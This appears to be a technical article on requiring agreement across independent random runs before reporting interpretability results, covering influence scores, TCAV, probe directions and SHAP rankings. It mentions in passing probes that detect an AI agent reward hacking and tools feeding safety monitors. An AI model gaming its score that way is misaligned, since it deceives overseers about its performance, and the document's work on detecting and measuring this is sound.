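# Requiring agreement between independent runs before reporting a stochastic interpretability result

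## What varies between runs, and what a reproducibility gate asks

Interpretability research tries to explain how parts of the input, internal components and training data influence a trained neural network's outputs. Many of its methods involve random choices, such as sampling inputs, perturbing them, or compressing long vectors with random projections. The networks themselves also start from random numbers. So two researchers can apply the same method to the same question and get different answers. Each complete execution of a method, with its own random choices, is called a run, and the number that fixes those choices is called a seed. A reproducibility gate is a proposed rule that researchers report a result as a finding only if independent runs agree to a stated degree.

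The rule is still a proposal. Its closest explicit forms are the significance test in TCAV (a method that checks whether a model uses a given human concept), a suggested minimum overlap for circuits, and some methods that abstain on unstable components. The reliability of interpretability results now matters in practice, though. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift by Anthropic's interpretability team towards safety work that can have an effect now or within 18 months. The team's tools already feed production monitors, but it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

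An attribution is a score for how much an input feature (such as an applicant's savings in a loan decision), a component inside the model, or a training example contributed to an output. Attribution to training examples is called influence. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) defines influence by leave-one-out, as the difference in loss (the model's error) on a test case between training with the example and training without it.

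A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when an AI agent is cheating to earn its score. A circuit is a small set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour, such as choosing the verb form that agrees with a noun. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) describes the usual way to find one, which is to intervene on each connection, measure how much the output changes, average over a dataset, and keep the connections whose average effect passes a cut-off.

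Suppose a language model gives a wrong answer to a question about a drug dose, and an auditor wants to know which of 1,000 training examples contributed to the error. Exact leave-one-out would require training 1,001 models, so the auditor uses an approximate method that gives each example a score. Before the auditor reports the ten highest-scoring examples, a colleague runs the same code with another seed, and four of the ten are different.

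### Where the randomness enters

Some of the disagreement comes from randomness in the method itself, called estimator randomness, which remains even when the studied model is unchanged. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) gives two examples from influence estimation: TRAK compresses the model's gradients with random projections, and EK-FAC uses random sampling to approximate the curvature of the loss. Other methods have no such randomness. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP, which scores each input feature by its average contribution across combinations of the other features, always gives a logistic regression model the same explanation. LIME's explanations, by contrast, can vary because it samples random perturbations of the input. The VXAI catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German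 AI research centre, accordingly treats consistency across repeated explanations as a necessary check only for nondeterministic methods.

The sample of inputs is a separate source of variation. If the auditor put the dosage question to the model in twenty wordings, the scores would depend on which wordings were used, even with a perfect estimator. Méloux and colleagues computed exact importance scores for the connections in GPT-2 small, a small language model, and the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean.

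Training is another source of randomness. Two models trained on identical data will differ if they start from different initial weights or see the data in a different order, so even an exact method would score the 1,000 examples differently for each. Vary and colleagues count the choice of trained model as part of the attribution method's noise. This is reasonable for their purpose, but a gate has to separate the method's noise from differences between the models.

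Agreement between runs that vary one of these sources doesn't show that runs varying the others would agree. A hundred SHAP runs on one logistic regression model will agree perfectly, but the explanation may change if the model is retrained. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated the two sources by using one seed for training and another for the explainer's sampling, and varying each while holding the other fixed. Retraining generally caused more of the disagreement on datasets of 392 and 988 rows, while the explainer's sampling caused more on datasets of about 45,000 rows.

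Even within training randomness the choice of what to vary can decide the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits and tested, for each pair of training and test images, whether the influence differed from zero by more than the noise. When the runs shared their initial weights and differed in the order of the data, the average p-value for influence-function estimates was 0.000. When the initial weights differed, it was 0.352. A researcher who had only shuffled the data would have thought the scores solid. (On a harder set of colour photographs the scores were noisy either way, at 0.484 and 0.575.)

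A common response to this variation is to fix the seed. This can make a run repeatable, so that anyone with the code gets the same 1,000 scores, but it does not make the result stable, because the example ranked first with seed 42 may be ranked two-hundredth with seed 43. Setting a seed does not guarantee repeatability either. In the Kernel SHAP setup that Hwang and colleagues used, the seed for one internal sampling step had no effect.

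The one good reason to fix training randomness is to study a particular model rather than the average behavior of retrained models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the expected squared error of an influence prediction into the squared gap between the prediction and the average output of retrained models, and the variance of those models' outputs around that average. No attribution method can reduce the variance, because it comes from the randomness of training. Fixing every random choice in training makes the variance zero, but it also changes what is being predicted, from what a newly trained model would do on average to what this particular model would have done with other data.

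Disagreement between retrained models does not count against the auditor's scores if the claim concerns the deployed model that gave the wrong dose, but it counts seriously against them if the claim is that such examples mislead models in general. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) offers another target, the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. A score for the average effect would miss an example that drastically changes this distribution but not its mean.

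### A model of the score

Classical test theory, the mathematics that psychologists developed for exam scores, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error with mean zero. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues that most evaluations assume this model without making the assumption explicit. Vary and colleagues write influence scores in much the same form, as an expected score plus zero-mean noise. But a method can be wrong in the same way every time, and its expected score then contains the error. So the expected score needs splitting:

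score in run *s* = target quantity + shared bias + run noise

Each of the auditor's 1,000 examples has a target quantity *t* (the true effect of removing it), a bias *b* that is the same in every run, and noise *e* that is drawn afresh in each run. For example, a method that overrates long documents because they produce larger gradients will overrate them with every seed. Real methods do seem to have biases of this sort. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), which studies preferences for particular words and positions, reports that attribution methods differ on the same model with the same seed, so at least some of them must add a bias of their own.

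Now correlate the scores from two runs across the 1,000 examples. Assume that the noise is independent between runs, unrelated to *t* and *b*, and equally large in both. All that the two lists have in common is *t* + *b*, so their covariance is Var(*t* + *b*). The variance of either list is Var(*t* + *b*) + Var(*e*). Dividing one by the other gives the seed-to-seed correlation:

*r* = Var(*t* + *b*) / [Var(*t* + *b*) + Var(*e*)]

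The correlation between runs, *r*, is the share of score variance that is not run noise. At *r* = 0.8, a fifth of the variance among the scores in any one run is noise. Published figures can be roughly converted to this scale using *r* = 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the ratio of noise variance to the rest. Vary and colleagues retrained models on many random subsets of their training data and estimated that λ for the models' outputs was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT, an older language model, on a question-answering task. These give an *r* of about 0.23, 0.72 and 0.84. The figures describe retraining, which researchers use to check influence scores, and not any attribution method. On CIFAR-10, one retraining per subset is too noisy to be a good check.

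Because *b* is in the numerator, *r* counts shared bias as agreement. Take two methods, both with a noise variance of 1. In one, the target quantity has variance 4 and there is no bias. In the other, the target quantity has variance 1 and an unrelated bias has variance 3. Both have *r* = 0.8, but the scores correlate with the truth at 0.89 in the unbiased method and at 0.45 in the biased one. No number of reruns would distinguish the two. Under this model, the correlation between one run's scores and the target quantity cannot exceed the square root of *r*. A low *r* is therefore strong evidence against the scores, but a high *r* only justifies checking them further.

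A reproducibility gate tests reliability. In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repetitions agree and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks. They used four methods to score each task for its effect on performance, then removed each method's top tenth and retrained. Rank correlation between runs ranged from 0.85 for influence functions to 0.70 for a baseline that scores tasks by how similar their internal representations are. Removing the top tenth by influence functions left classification performance 0.008 lower than removing a random tenth did, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is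 perfect. Removing the similarity baseline's top tenth left performance 0.005 higher than random removal did.

The effects are small, and the study used only four random removals for comparison. The four methods ranked in the same order by agreement between runs as by the damage caused by removing their top picks. But a gate at 0.65 would have passed all four, including the one whose top picks mattered no more than random ones.

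The value of *r* depends on the items as well as the method. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a reliability statistic can describe the set of responses being evaluated while appearing to describe the judge. For example, if Var(*t* + *b*) is 4 and the noise variance is 1, *r* is 0.8. If the pool is replaced with 1,000 examples that all have nearly the same small effect, so that Var(*t* + *b*) is 0.25, the same method with the same noise has an *r* of 0.2. An auditor could therefore pass a gate by adding a few examples with obvious and very large influence to the pool.

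### Four choices that make a gate

A requirement that independent runs agree can be applied only once it specifies what to rerun, how to measure agreement, what threshold to use and what happens when runs fail to meet it.

The claim determines what the auditor needs to rerun. For a claim about the deployed model, the auditor reruns the estimator with new random projections and perhaps rewords the question; for a claim about the data in general, the auditor has to retrain the model. Reruns can be slow even without retraining. In the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, one SHAP configuration covering 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and five runs took five times as long. Auditors may therefore be tempted to rerun only the quickest steps and report the agreement as if it covered every source of variation.

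Measures of agreement can conflict. The DFKI catalogue includes studies that count identical explanations across runs and others that compute the variance of feature weights. Hwang and colleagues compared pairs of runs by the distance between their score vectors and by the overlap of their top three features, with a randomised baseline for each. On a credit dataset with one neural model, the share of comparisons that exceeded the distance baseline rounded to 0%, while 49% exceeded the baseline for the top three. This can happen when scores are nearly tied, because tiny changes in score then alter the ranking. Since the auditor means to name ten examples, the relevant measure is the overlap of the top ten, not *r* over all 1,000.

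In the auditor's two runs, six examples appear in both lists and fourteen appear in at least one, for a Jaccard index (overlap divided by union) of 0.43. Two random lists of ten out of 1,000 would share 0.1 examples on average, so the agreement is far above chance. It is also far below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for circuits. The result meets a threshold for detecting any signal but not one for establishing that each named example belongs on the list.

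An auditor whose result fails the gate may still have something to report. Méloux and colleagues ask only for caveats about the circuit's reliability. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting influence scores only for pairs of training and test examples where the effect is clearly larger than the noise, though such pairs were rare in their experiments. The auditor might also make a coarser claim. When Bouadi and colleagues added up scores by the process that had generated each training task, agreement between runs rose modestly for all four methods, for example from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions and from 0.70 to 0.72 for the similarity baseline. An auditor who cannot defend a list of ten documents may still be able to defend the claim that one source of documents mattered more than the rest, provided that claim passes its own gate.

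## The TCAV significance test for concept vectors and probes

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) included an early rule against reporting unstable results. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to answer questions such as whether an image classifier relies on stripes when it recognises a zebra. No single input or output of the network represents "striped", so the analyst first has to find a direction in the activations that does.

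The analyst collects a set of images that show the concept, such as photos of striped objects, and a set of random images. The concept set can be small, and some of the 2017 experiments used 30 images from a search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. If the layer has *m* activations, each image becomes a point in *m*-dimensional space. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the concept points and the random points. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the concept side.

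Next, the analyst checks whether the zebra output responds to this direction. For each zebra image, the sensitivity is

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

where *a* is the image's activations at the chosen layer, *h* is the rest of the network up to the zebra output, and *v* is the CAV. *S* is positive if a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra output. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images with a positive *S*. If 80 of 100 images have one, the score is 0.8, however large or small the individual sensitivities are.

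Any set of images, even a random one, yields a CAV and therefore a score. So Kim and colleagues trained each CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, using a different batch of random images for comparison each time, and ran a two-sided t-test on the scores. They counted a concept as related to the class only if the test rejected a mean score of 0.5, which they took to mean no relation. They also halved the significance level to correct for multiple tests. Their paper shows only CAVs that passed, so readers cannot tell how many failed.

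This test has most parts of a reproducibility gate, but its threshold applies to the mean of the runs, not to their agreement.

### A significant mean with scattered runs

If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their mean is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. A mean of 0.52 is 2.24 standard errors above 0.5, which is significant at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.026) but just misses the halved level of 2.5%. A mean of 0.53 is easily significant at both levels. But if the scores are roughly normally distributed around 0.53, about 44% of the runs fall below 0.5, and an analyst who had done only one of those runs would have concluded that stripes count against a zebra prediction.

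The scatter can be even worse if the chosen layer feeds the output through a purely linear step. ∇*h* is then the same for every image, so all the zebra images get the same *S* and each run scores exactly 0 or 1. Suppose 280 of the 500 runs score 1 and 220 score 0. The mean is 0.56, the p-value is about 0.007, and the concept passes the test, even though almost half the runs imply that stripes lower the zebra output for every zebra image and the rest imply that stripes raise it.

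A rule requiring runs to agree would be much harder to satisfy. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean would have to be about 0.83 for 95% of runs to fall on the same side of 0.5. Unlike agreement, the t-test result also depends on the number of runs. With 20 runs instead of 500 and the same standard deviation, the standard error is 0.045, and a mean of 0.53 is no longer significantly different from 0.5.

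A fair reply is that if the reported result is the mean of 500 runs, only the mean has to be reproducible. It is, because a second batch of 500 would usually give a mean within 0.025 of the first. I think this reply works for the claim "the average score is 0.53", but that claim is very weak.

It does not help anyone who takes the CAV from a single run and uses it, for example to steer the model.

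The comparison with 0.5 is also questionable, because meaningless directions may not average 0.5 for a given layer and class. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) takes the safer approach of training a set of CAVs on random images only and using their mean score as the baseline for each layer.

### What more random images can and cannot fix

The obvious way to reduce variation between runs is to use more random images in each. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved under mild conditions that, with the concept examples held fixed, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/*N* as the number of random examples *N* grows. They then trained 50 CAVs at each of several values of *N* between 10 and 300, repeated this ten times, and found roughly the predicted decline for image, tabular, text and image-and-text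 models.

The sensitivity of any one image follows the same law, since *S* is the CAV multiplied by a fixed gradient, but the TCAV score often does not. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the score's variance fell at first and then levelled off, even as the CAV kept stabilizing. They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity is close to zero. The score records only the sign of *S*, so a tiny change in the CAV can switch a borderline image's contribution from 0 to 1.

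*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of this. For one image, *S* is normally distributed around a true sensitivity μ with variance σ²/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. The chance of a positive vote is Φ(√*N* μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is zero, the vote is a coin flip with variance 1/4 at every *N*. If μ is a tenth of σ, 400 random examples make the vote positive 98% of the time. If μ is a hundredth of σ, the same consistency takes 40,000. So a score's variance can look constant as *N* rises from 10 to 300 even when no image has a sensitivity of exactly zero.

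How much this matters depends on how many images are borderline. Schnoor and colleagues tested ten visual attributes and ten bird species with 40, 160 and 400 examples, retraining the CAV 250 times in each setting. The variance of the class score still fell as the number of examples grew, but more slowly than 1/*N*.

The two papers disagree about how to use a fixed supply of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs of modest size for a stable score, because averaging *s* independent runs divides the variance by *s*. (For a stable vector, they recommend one large run, with the CAV computed as the difference between the mean activations of the two sets.) Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller runs are noisier and that the noise moves the average score towards 0.5.

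Both can be right, because under the normal model splitting helps with borderline images but does harm with fairly clear ones. For an image with μ = 0, splitting 400 examples into five runs of 80 lowers the variance of the vote from 0.25 to 0.05. For an image with μ at a tenth of σ, the same split lowers the expected vote from 0.98 to 0.81 and raises the variance from 0.022 to 0.030.

Schnoor and colleagues instead propose replacing the hard vote with Φ(α*S*), which is near 0 or 1 when *S* is far from zero and near 1/2 when *S* is close to it. With one choice of α, each vote equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the noise in the CAV. A borderline image then contributes about 1/2 instead of flipping between yes and no. In the bird experiments, the smoothing barely changed the ranking of concepts, so it mainly affects the level of confidence the scores indicate.

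### Linear probes: steady accuracy, unsteady direction

A CAV is the weight vector of a linear probe, so the same questions arise for probes in general. A probe can vary between runs both in how well it predicts and in which direction it finds.

A probe's accuracy usually varies little between seeds. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) refitted linear probes with six to ten seeds on fixed models, including one of the board game Othello, and the probes' skill score moved by at most 0.0007. This is expected because logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given dataset, so fitting to completion gives the same probe from any starting point. Requiring agreement between runs that differ only in their starting point would therefore reject almost no results.

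Probe scores vary little between runs on the same dataset, but can vary much more when the probes are tested on a different one. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) refitted probes on an image generator three times, with a new training subset and a new initialisation each time. Across 210 conditions on one image dataset, the median standard deviation of accuracy was 0.75 percentage points and the largest was 2.09. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) probed 11 language models for whether their answers were correct. The standard deviation across seeds was below 0.02 for ten of them, on a scale where a perfect score is 1, but it rose to about 0.20 when the probes for two of the models were tested on a different dataset.

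Weak probes also tend to vary more between seeds. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained syntax probes on seven language models with three seeds each. Accuracy stayed between 0.979 and 1.000 on the largest model, but it was 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 on one small Gemma model. A single run on that Gemma model could have led to quite different conclusions depending on the seed.

Direction is another matter. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured it alongside accuracy. They used 100 pairs of messages in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba, one message pleased and the other annoyed, spread over 25 topics. Ten topics served to choose a layer in each of four language models. The team then repeatedly split the other fifteen topics into two groups, computed a sentiment direction from each group, and took the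 cosine between the two directions (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular). They did this both for the difference between the mean activations and for the weights of a logistic-regression probe. The results for one model, Gemma 4 12B, read at the last token of each message, were:

| Language | Probe accuracy | Cosine, difference of means | Cosine, probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.992 | 0.812 | 0.397 |
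| Hausa | 0.808 | 0.609 | 0.148 |
| Yoruba | 0.625 | 0.216 | 0.116 |

In English, the sentiment probe was almost never wrong, yet the directions found by probes trained on different topics were about 67 degrees apart. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so this is far more agreement than chance would produce, but it is a poor basis for calling any one of them "the" sentiment direction.

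The design is limited because the runs differ in topic rather than optimiser seed, each direction was computed from only about 30 pairs, and the accuracies come from probes trained on the ten topics used to select layers. The team also chose the layers to maximise agreement between differences of means, which favours that method. Even so, the difference of means was more reproducible in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of reading the activations that they could compare.

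Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) point to a likely cause in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. A classifier's weights also cancel noise, so they need not point along the difference between the classes. Suppose one activation carries the concept plus noise, and a second carries only the same noise. The difference of means involves only the first. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so the second gets a large weight although it holds no information about the concept. Working out which of thousands of activations share noise takes a lot of data, and with 30 pairs the answer may well change from sample to sample. Said and colleagues did not test this explanation.

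Low cosines can also exaggerate the disagreement between probes. If activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8 but give almost identical predictions, because the data hardly vary along the second axis. Weighting the cosine by the variance of the data raises it to 0.998. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), this weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well truthfulness probes transferred between domains, against 56% for the ordinary cosine.

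The weighted cosine is the better measure of agreement when the researcher wants to use the vector for detection. If the researcher plans to steer the model by adding the vector to its activations, the ordinary cosine is more suitable, because the vector's components in low-variance directions are added too.

Probe directions can be stable. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) refitted probes for chemical properties on 100 random resamples of the training set, and the median cosine with a reference direction was close to 1 for nearly all properties. This is an easier test than splitting by topic, because resamples of one dataset share many examples.

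### The concept examples stay the same

All 500 runs of the TCAV test use the same concept images, and only the random images change. If the striped photos mostly show animals, every CAV will partly mean "animal", and the result will count as agreement in the t-test. In the previous section's model of the score, this error is part of the shared bias *b*. A good probe score does not rule out this error, since probes can do well even on networks with random weights.

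To create a case with a known answer, Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images in which triangles were the only red shapes. They then tested which concepts mattered for the class "striped triangles". Red scored high, along with stripes and triangles. But the network had correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour, so it was unlikely to be using red. Red scored high because its CAV also partly represented "triangle".

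The choice of comparison images can cause a similar problem. For a skin-cancer classifier, Nicolson and colleagues trained 30 CAVs per medical concept, each with a new random set of comparison images, but the CAVs separated the images with only 50–65% accuracy. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%. It also made CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, more similar to each other than to the CAVs for most other concepts, probably because they now shared a comparison set. With either kind of comparison image, many TCAV scores were consistent across layers and matched what a doctor would expect, but the researchers still concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores.

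Agreement can even be highest where the direction is wrong. In one of the Yoruba tests by Said and colleagues, the layer with the most reproducible "sentiment" direction had a cosine of 0.943 between topic groups, but that direction also had a cosine of 0.997 with one that separated long messages from short ones. The team rejected the layer because they had set a limit in advance on overlap with sentence length, but they would have preferred it if they had judged by agreement alone.

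Some of this can be tested by varying the concept examples, which TCAV holds fixed. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes 1,036 concept vectors built from short stories. The researchers split each concept's stories into two halves, with 500 stories for each pole of the concept, and built a vector from each half. In all three models, every concept's distance from its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the estimated noise in its own direction. This is good evidence that the vectors are distinct. But both halves come from the same collection, so a stylistic habit shared by all of a concept's stories would appear in both vectors. Detecting that would require collecting new examples from a different source.

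## Feature attributions across sampling and retraining

Feature attribution scores every input the model receives, such as each line of a loan application, whereas a concept vector tests one property the analyst chose in advance. SHAP, the most widely used attribution method, uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output.

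To find a Shapley value, put the features in some order and reveal them to the model one at a time, noting how much the output changes when each one arrives. A feature's value is its average change over all possible orders:

φ(*j*) = average over orders of [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* is the set of features revealed before *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when it knows only the features in *S*.

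Thirty features form more than a billion possible sets. TreeSHAP uses a shortcut to compute exact values for models built from decision trees. KernelSHAP works for any model, but it evaluates only a random sample of the sets. It also fills in the features missing from each set with values from a background sample of other cases. Both samples can change from run to run.

### Sampling noise in one model

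Suppose that knowing an applicant's savings raises a credit score by 11 points, knowing their income raises it by 10, and knowing both raises it by 11, because the two carry almost the same information. If savings is added first, savings gets 11 points and income gets 0. If income is added first, income gets 10 and savings gets 1. Each happens in half of all orders, so the Shapley values are 6 for savings and 5 for income (assuming the other features don't interact with these two).

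An analyst who samples a single order has an even chance of ranking income first. In each order, savings leads by 11 points or income leads by 9, so savings' lead over income has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. Over *n* sampled orders, the standard error of the average lead is 10/√*n*.

| Sampled orders | Standard error of the gap | Chance that income ranks first | Chance that two runs disagree |
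|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 38% | 47% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 14% | 22% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Halving the noise takes four times as many samples. That can take a lot of compute, but it always works, so requiring runs to agree is practical here. If two runs disagree about the top feature, the analyst can sample more orders or call the two features tied.

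More sampling cannot remove a real difference between two models. If the lender retrains, the new model might rely slightly more on income, with Shapley values of 5 for savings and 6 for income. Even with a million sampled orders, the old and new models would still rank the two features differently, because each ranking is correct for its own model.

### Fifty models and 435 pairs of features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured both kinds of variation on a standard breast cancer dataset with 30 features for each of 569 tumours. The features form 435 pairs, and they called a pair unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time.

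KernelSHAP was first run 20 times on one fixed neural network, each time with a new background sample. With 50 cases in the sample, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, and with 200 cases 4% were. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable. The order of "worst perimeter" and "worst area", two measurements of the largest cell nuclei, never changed with resampling but flipped 40% of the time across the retrained networks.

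The 87% probably overstates the effect of the training seed, because in most of these experiments changing the seed also changed the split between training and test data. A cleaner test used 50 XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees. All 50 had the same training and test sets, and TreeSHAP added no sampling noise. The seed only changed which 80% of the rows each tree was trained on. Even so, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable.

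When each seed also had its own split, the figure rose to 162 pairs (37%). Caraker and colleagues attribute the increase to the changing test sets, but a new split also changes the training rows, so some of the increase may be a further effect of retraining.

These proportions may not hold for larger datasets, because this dataset is small and Hwang and colleagues found that retraining outweighed sampling only on their smaller datasets.

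One of the control experiments shows that a gate can miss instability if it varies only the seed. With row sampling switched off, XGBoost ignores the seed, so all 50 models gave identical rankings and such a gate would have passed every pair. When the researchers instead fixed the seed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs were unstable.

### Why no ranking can satisfy every model

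Caraker and colleagues proved a theorem about this, and checked the proof by computer. It concerns three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

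The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear (strongly correlated with one another). Suppose savings matters more than income in one trained model and less in another. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say savings above income. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second.

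Collinearity matters only because it makes the opening supposition likely. If two features are perfectly interchangeable and the training procedure is not biased towards either, it is equally likely to produce a model that favours either one, so two independently trained models will favour different features about half the time.

Real features are rarely interchangeable, even when they are highly correlated. Worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their importance ranking flipped 48% of the time across the XGBoost models. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but one is clearly more important, and their ranking flipped only 2% of the time. In data from the lender Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, although one had a correlation of 0.86. Instability is still common. In 52 of 77 public datasets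 (68%), at least one correlated pair flipped more than 10% of the time across 20 models.

The theorem allows a SHAP ranking to be exactly right about the single model it describes, because its definition of stability requires one ranking to serve all models. It only rules out presenting that ranking as a fact about the data or about the model that the next training run produces.

### Text models that are equally accurate

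Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained CamemBERT, a French language model, to tell news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the seed between runs. To rule out differences in model quality as the cause of disagreement, they compared only models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, on articles that the models classified alike. They explained each decision using relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the layers and gives every word a score, and found that the explanations still varied between models.

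Bogaert and colleagues conclude that researchers need to describe the whole distribution of explanations. If every possible explanation were equally likely, showing a reader any one of them would be arbitrary. They tested one model, one explanation method and one task, and do not claim that variable explanations are less convincing to readers. A simpler classifier built on linguistic features gave the same explanation every time, but it was less accurate.

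In a follow-up paper, *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert trained 200 models and kept the 100 most accurate. For one 51-word text, they reduced each explanation to its seven highest-scoring words. Across all 100 seeds, these explanations included only ten different words when just the final classification layer had been trained, but most of the words in the text when all the weights had been trained.

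The follow-up also compares ways of measuring stability. One is a signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the average scores across words divided by the variance of each word's score across seeds. Suppose two models give four words the scores (5, 4, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 1, 0). The average is (4, 3, 2, 1), and both models rank the words in that order. Swapping the two models' scores for the second and fourth words gives (5, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 1, 2). The average and the spread for each word stay the same, so the ratio does too, but the models now disagree about the most important word. The correlation of each explanation with the average reflects this disagreement, falling from 1 for both models to 0.87 and 0.60. Bogaert and colleagues therefore prefer the correlation for comparing settings, and box plots for seeing which words are responsible for the instability.

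### When the average describes no model

A correlation with the average is informative only if the average resembles the explanations it came from. Suppose half of all retrained credit models give savings 10 points and income 0, and the other half do the reverse. The average gives each feature 5 points, which matches none of the models. Such a split is plausible when the two features are correlated. Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weights to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others.

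Deleting the savings figure would badly affect half of the models and leave the rest untouched. The average explanation gives each feature 5 points, so a reader would expect a moderate effect on every model. Pairs of runs would either agree perfectly or disagree completely, and an analyst who looked only at the average agreement would miss this pattern.

In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) looked for such groups by training 1,000 models on each of several splits of a dataset and clustering their SHAP scores. For logistic regression on the breast cancer data, the explanations formed two clusters in all ten splits. In one split, the clusters had 663 and 337 models, both with an accuracy of about 96%, and the average explanation lay in the sparse region between them. Bensmail calls this average a "ghost explanation" because it may not match any model that training produced.

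The evidence for separate clusters is weaker than it looks because the logistic regression runs used different penalties on large weights, ranging from very strong to very weak. The solver is deterministic, so the seeds did not cause the differences between runs. With the penalty fixed, all 1,000 explanations fell into a single cluster.

Bensmail argues that the penalty does not explain the clusters, because each cluster contains the full range of penalties. This is hard to reconcile with a deterministic solver, whose solution on fixed data changes smoothly with the penalty. Models with nearly equal penalties should then have nearly equal explanations.

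The method as described may also create clusters. It subtracts the average from each explanation and rescales the result to length one. If the explanations were spread evenly along a straight line, this would send everything on one side of the average to one point and everything on the other side to another.

Random forests, which average many trees built on random samples of the data, gave two partly overlapping groups. Their seeds varied, but so did settings such as the depth and number of trees.

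The warning about averages still holds despite these doubts. Bensmail's plots for logistic regression on the breast cancer data show a smooth arc, and the average of points on an arc usually lies off the arc, whether or not the points form clusters. Models at different places along the arc can also behave differently, and when they do, their explanations ought to differ. For one patient with a malignant tumour, a model in one cluster predicted a 0.72 probability of malignancy, while a model in the other predicted 0.04.

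### What a consensus ranking is about

Averaging is still the main remedy. Caraker and colleagues propose computing each feature's importance in *M* independently trained models and ranking the features by their mean importance. Suppose the true gap between two features' mean importances is Δ, and the gap varies between models with standard deviation σ. If the variation is roughly normal, averaging *M* models puts the pair in the wrong order with probability Φ(−√*M* Δ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Keeping this probability below 5% takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models.

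For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120 as the number of models needed. The reported flip rate for this pair was 45% for single models, 30% for averages of 25, and zero for averages of 50. The zero means little because the researchers had only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 used the same models. By their formula, an average of 50 new models would rank the two features in the wrong order about 14% of the time.

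When two features are perfectly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough to rank them reliably, because one will always come out slightly ahead by luck. The consensus is stable only if it reports such pairs as ties, which the proposed workflow does when the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors.

Another method leaves features unranked when their confidence intervals overlap. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.5 between features, its rankings flipped only 0.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a consensus of 25 models and 16% for a single model. The rate was this low because the method ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs. A reproducibility gate would withhold results in much the same way.

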